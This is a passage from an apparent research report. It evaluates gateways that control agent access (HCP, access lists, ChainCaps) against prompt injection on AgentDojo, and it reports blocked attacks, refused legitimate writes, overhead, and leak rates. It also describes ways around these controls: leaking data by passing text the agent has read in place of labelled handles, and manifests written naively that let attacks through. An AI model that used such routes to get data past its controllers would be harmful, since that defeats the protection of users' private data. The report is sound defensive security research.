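Some rules have no check to remove. For example, HCP satisfies I1 by ignoring tool descriptions when making decisions, so the test changes only the description and confirms that the decision stays the same. Grant matching supports several rules, so removing it breaks them all at once.

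### Live models on AgentDojo

Liu next ran two live models, one from the GPT family and one from DeepSeek, on 24 AgentDojo tasks. Each model ran under three separate conditions: no controller, the access lists, and HCP.

The grants came from AgentDojo's reference solutions. Both controllers allowed a write only if it matched one in the solution to the user's task. For the invoice agent, this would mean giving the gateway the correct payee and amount in advance. An attacker's write will almost never match, so how much useful work the controllers allow is more informative than how many attacks they block.

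GPT never attempted the attacker's action, so its runs don't show whether the controllers would have blocked it. DeepSeek reached four attacker goals without a controller and none with either controller. Some planned DeepSeek sessions never ran, so they can't be counted as failed attacks.

With no injection, GPT completed three fewer of the 24 tasks under the access lists than without a controller, and two fewer under HCP. Under HCP, it completed two tasks that it failed under the access lists, and failed one that it had completed under them. Since both controllers enforce the same grants, these differences probably come from the model acting differently on each run.

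These numbers are too small for a statistical test to find anything. Liu used a sign-flip test, which asks how often a difference this large would appear if each changed task were equally likely to have gone either way. If k tasks changed, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns. At best, the observed pattern and its mirror image are the two most extreme ones, so the p-value can't be smaller than

2 / 2ᵏ

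With three changed tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. At least six tasks would have to change for it to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and no comparison had more than three. So the lack of a significant difference between HCP and the access lists is not evidence that they perform equally. The individual decisions are better evidence. In 1,012 live calls (484 under the access lists and 528 under HCP), neither system made a decision that disagreed with the grants.

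In a follow-up, the attacker knew the reference solution and had two rounds in which to adapt. The follow-up used 24 new tasks and three more models. No attack succeeded, even without a controller, so once again the runs could measure only the cost of control. The table counts completed tasks and leaves out sessions that reached a turn or call limit:

| Controller | Completed without injections | Completed in the first round of injections |
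|---|---|---|
| None | 68 of 69 | 68 of 72 |
| Access lists | 60 of 68 | 57 of 70 |
| HCP | 59 of 67 | 59 of 70 |

Each controller cost the agents roughly one task in ten.

### Were the refused calls legitimate?

Across both live studies, the controllers refused 241 writes. Liu compared each one with the reference solution:

- 219 differed in substance from every reference write made with the same tool, for example in the date or the object.
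- 15 used a tool that doesn't appear in the reference solution.
- 6 were unclear.
- 1 was equivalent to a reference write.

Liu calls 97% of the refused writes substantive deviations. That figure includes the 15 writes that had no reference to compare against, and Liu does not determine whether those were legitimate or malicious. Without them, the figure is 91%.

A substantive deviation can also be harmless. If a user asks for a meeting after lunch, the reference solution may set it for two o'clock when half past two would also have worked. Of the 241 refusals, 42 occurred in follow-up sessions that contained no attack. When Liu executed every refused write separately on a copy of the test world, only five achieved an attacker's goal. The number of legitimate writes among the other 236 is unknown, because some may have been earlier steps in an attack and others mistakes by the model.

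Looser matching wouldn't have let any of the 241 writes pass. Liu tried accepting other date formats, other names for the same city, and differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces. Ignoring capitalization is also risky, because one test showed that it could treat two different recipients as the same.

A company has to write broader grants than these because it has no answer key to copy them from. Broader grants should refuse fewer legitimate payments but will also let more harmful ones through.

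### Text that leaves its handle

I6 covers data that moves through the transfer function. Suppose the invoice agent has a handle to a salary sheet and permission to use an outside translation tool that doesn't accept personal data. If the agent sends the handle through the transfer function, both systems check the sheet's label and block the transfer. But if the agent reads the sheet and passes the text to the same tool as an ordinary argument, the call succeeds, because the sheet's label doesn't carry over to text the agent has read.

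Liu tested a stricter policy, sealed reads, under which reading classified data returns a handle that the caller can transfer but not open. This closed the route, but the system also refused to show the data to callers who were entitled to see it. Sealing also fails if the agent can get the text elsewhere, for example from an e-mail that quotes the sheet.

SecureClaw reduces this drawback by giving the agent short summaries, which it generates with fixed rules rather than a language model. A summary keeps at most eight fields or items from each group of data, cuts text off after 512 characters and replaces e-mail addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens. Summaries still release some information by design, so a secret near the start of an ordinary text field could reach the agent.

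Ma and Schmid used AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks in final answers and in messages between agents. They found leaks in 94% of cases without a defence, 94% with *Faramesh*, which checks only effects, and 3% with SecureClaw.

Another approach is to track where each value may go. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give every value a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into a result y, the new budget is

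B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the largest budget that the tool's output may have. If the agent may only display the salary sheet but may send public news anywhere, it may only display a summary of the two. Budgets can shrink but never grow, unless somebody issues a signed token for one particular exception.

ChainCaps can't determine which parts of the model's context influenced its output, so it keeps one budget for the whole context and narrows it whenever the agent reads something restricted. After reading the salary sheet, the agent may be unable to e-mail a supplier even to say that a delivery is late.

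Liu combined ChainCaps's core engine with the access lists and found that the session-wide budget stopped leaks of plain text only by also refusing unrelated work. In the same series of 132 test conditions, which also used a browser-automation server, explicit transfers and sealed reads blocked every leak through a handle and every write after revocation, without refusing unrelated work.

Jiang and colleagues report much better results for their complete system, ChainCaps. On 82 tasks with five models, it reduced the attack success rate from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and agents still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. But on a harder set of ordinary tasks, it wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% if it reset the context budget between tasks. ChainCaps also depends on manifests, files in which people describe what each tool reads and where it can send data. In one test, it blocked every attack with manifests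 written by experts, but only 27.3% with naive manifests, and agents using the naive ones completed only half of the ordinary tasks.

The two sets of results are compatible. Liu connected the engine through a local bridge instead of running the full ChainCaps proxy, and focused on sessions that mix restricted data with unrelated work.

### Time and memory

HCP added 0.26 milliseconds to the median time for copying a file in one pass and 0.31 in another, which is negligible next to a model call. Liu also found that HCP spent 0.13 milliseconds outside MCP calls, while ChainCaps spent more than 25 times as long, or over 3 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues measured an overhead of only 0.13 milliseconds per tool call for their own proxy, so the bridge may account for much of the gap.

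The two gateways differed more in memory use. Over 1,000 workflows, HCP's memory use grew by 7.7 megabytes and the access-list system's grew by 0.7 megabytes. HCP also stored 10,003 audit records during the run. It keeps these records only in memory, so an investigator couldn't read them after a crash.

### Handles against access lists

The two systems protected equally well because they made the same checks. The study therefore gives no reason to think that handles are better than access lists for deciding whether to allow a single call.

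A proof by Rajani and colleagues predicts this result. They showed that, in a small programming language, access control and capabilities both prevent code from writing anything the policy forbids. The two mechanisms differ in when they intervene. Suppose a program may write to variable r₁ but not to r₂. Access control lets the program store a reference to r₂ in r₁ and stops it only if it later tries to write to r₂, whereas capabilities prevent it from obtaining that reference at all. A test that checks only whether the forbidden write happens will therefore give the same result for both.

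HCP's handles are also not capabilities in Miller's sense. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro say that one property separating capability systems from access lists is that naming a resource always carries the authority to use it. HCP handles lack this property, because a second caller who learns a handle still can't read the data. HCP also searches its own table for a suitable grant, whereas a program that uses object capabilities must choose which reference to use. So the experiment compared two systems that both look up permissions by caller.

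The ownership check makes a stolen handle useless to the thief, but it also means that an agent can't just pass on its handle when it wants a sub-agent to continue its work. With object capabilities, the agent could pass on its proxy, and the sub-agent could then make the same requests and no others.

Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities look equivalent only when the table of who may use what is fixed. They differ when the table changes, as programs start other programs and pass on access. Liu's scripted cases start with the callers and grants already in place, so they mostly test the situation where the two designs should agree.

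Capabilities don't remove the need to check arguments either. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent only some confused-deputy attacks. Capabilities help when the attacker has to supply a reference, as the user of Hardy's compiler would have had to, but not when the attacker only influences what the deputy does with its own references. The invoice gateway therefore has to check the payee, whether its permissions come from handles or from an access list.

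Liu excludes the threats that object capabilities should help most against. HCP gives each adapter a live object from HCP's own runtime. A hostile adapter in the same process could use that object to call HCP's internal functions or change its data, so Liu assumes that adapters are honest. Liu also doesn't claim that every action of arbitrary JavaScript passes through the checks. The study therefore doesn't test whether a request-only proxy does its main job, which is to keep `bank` out of reach of other code in the same process.
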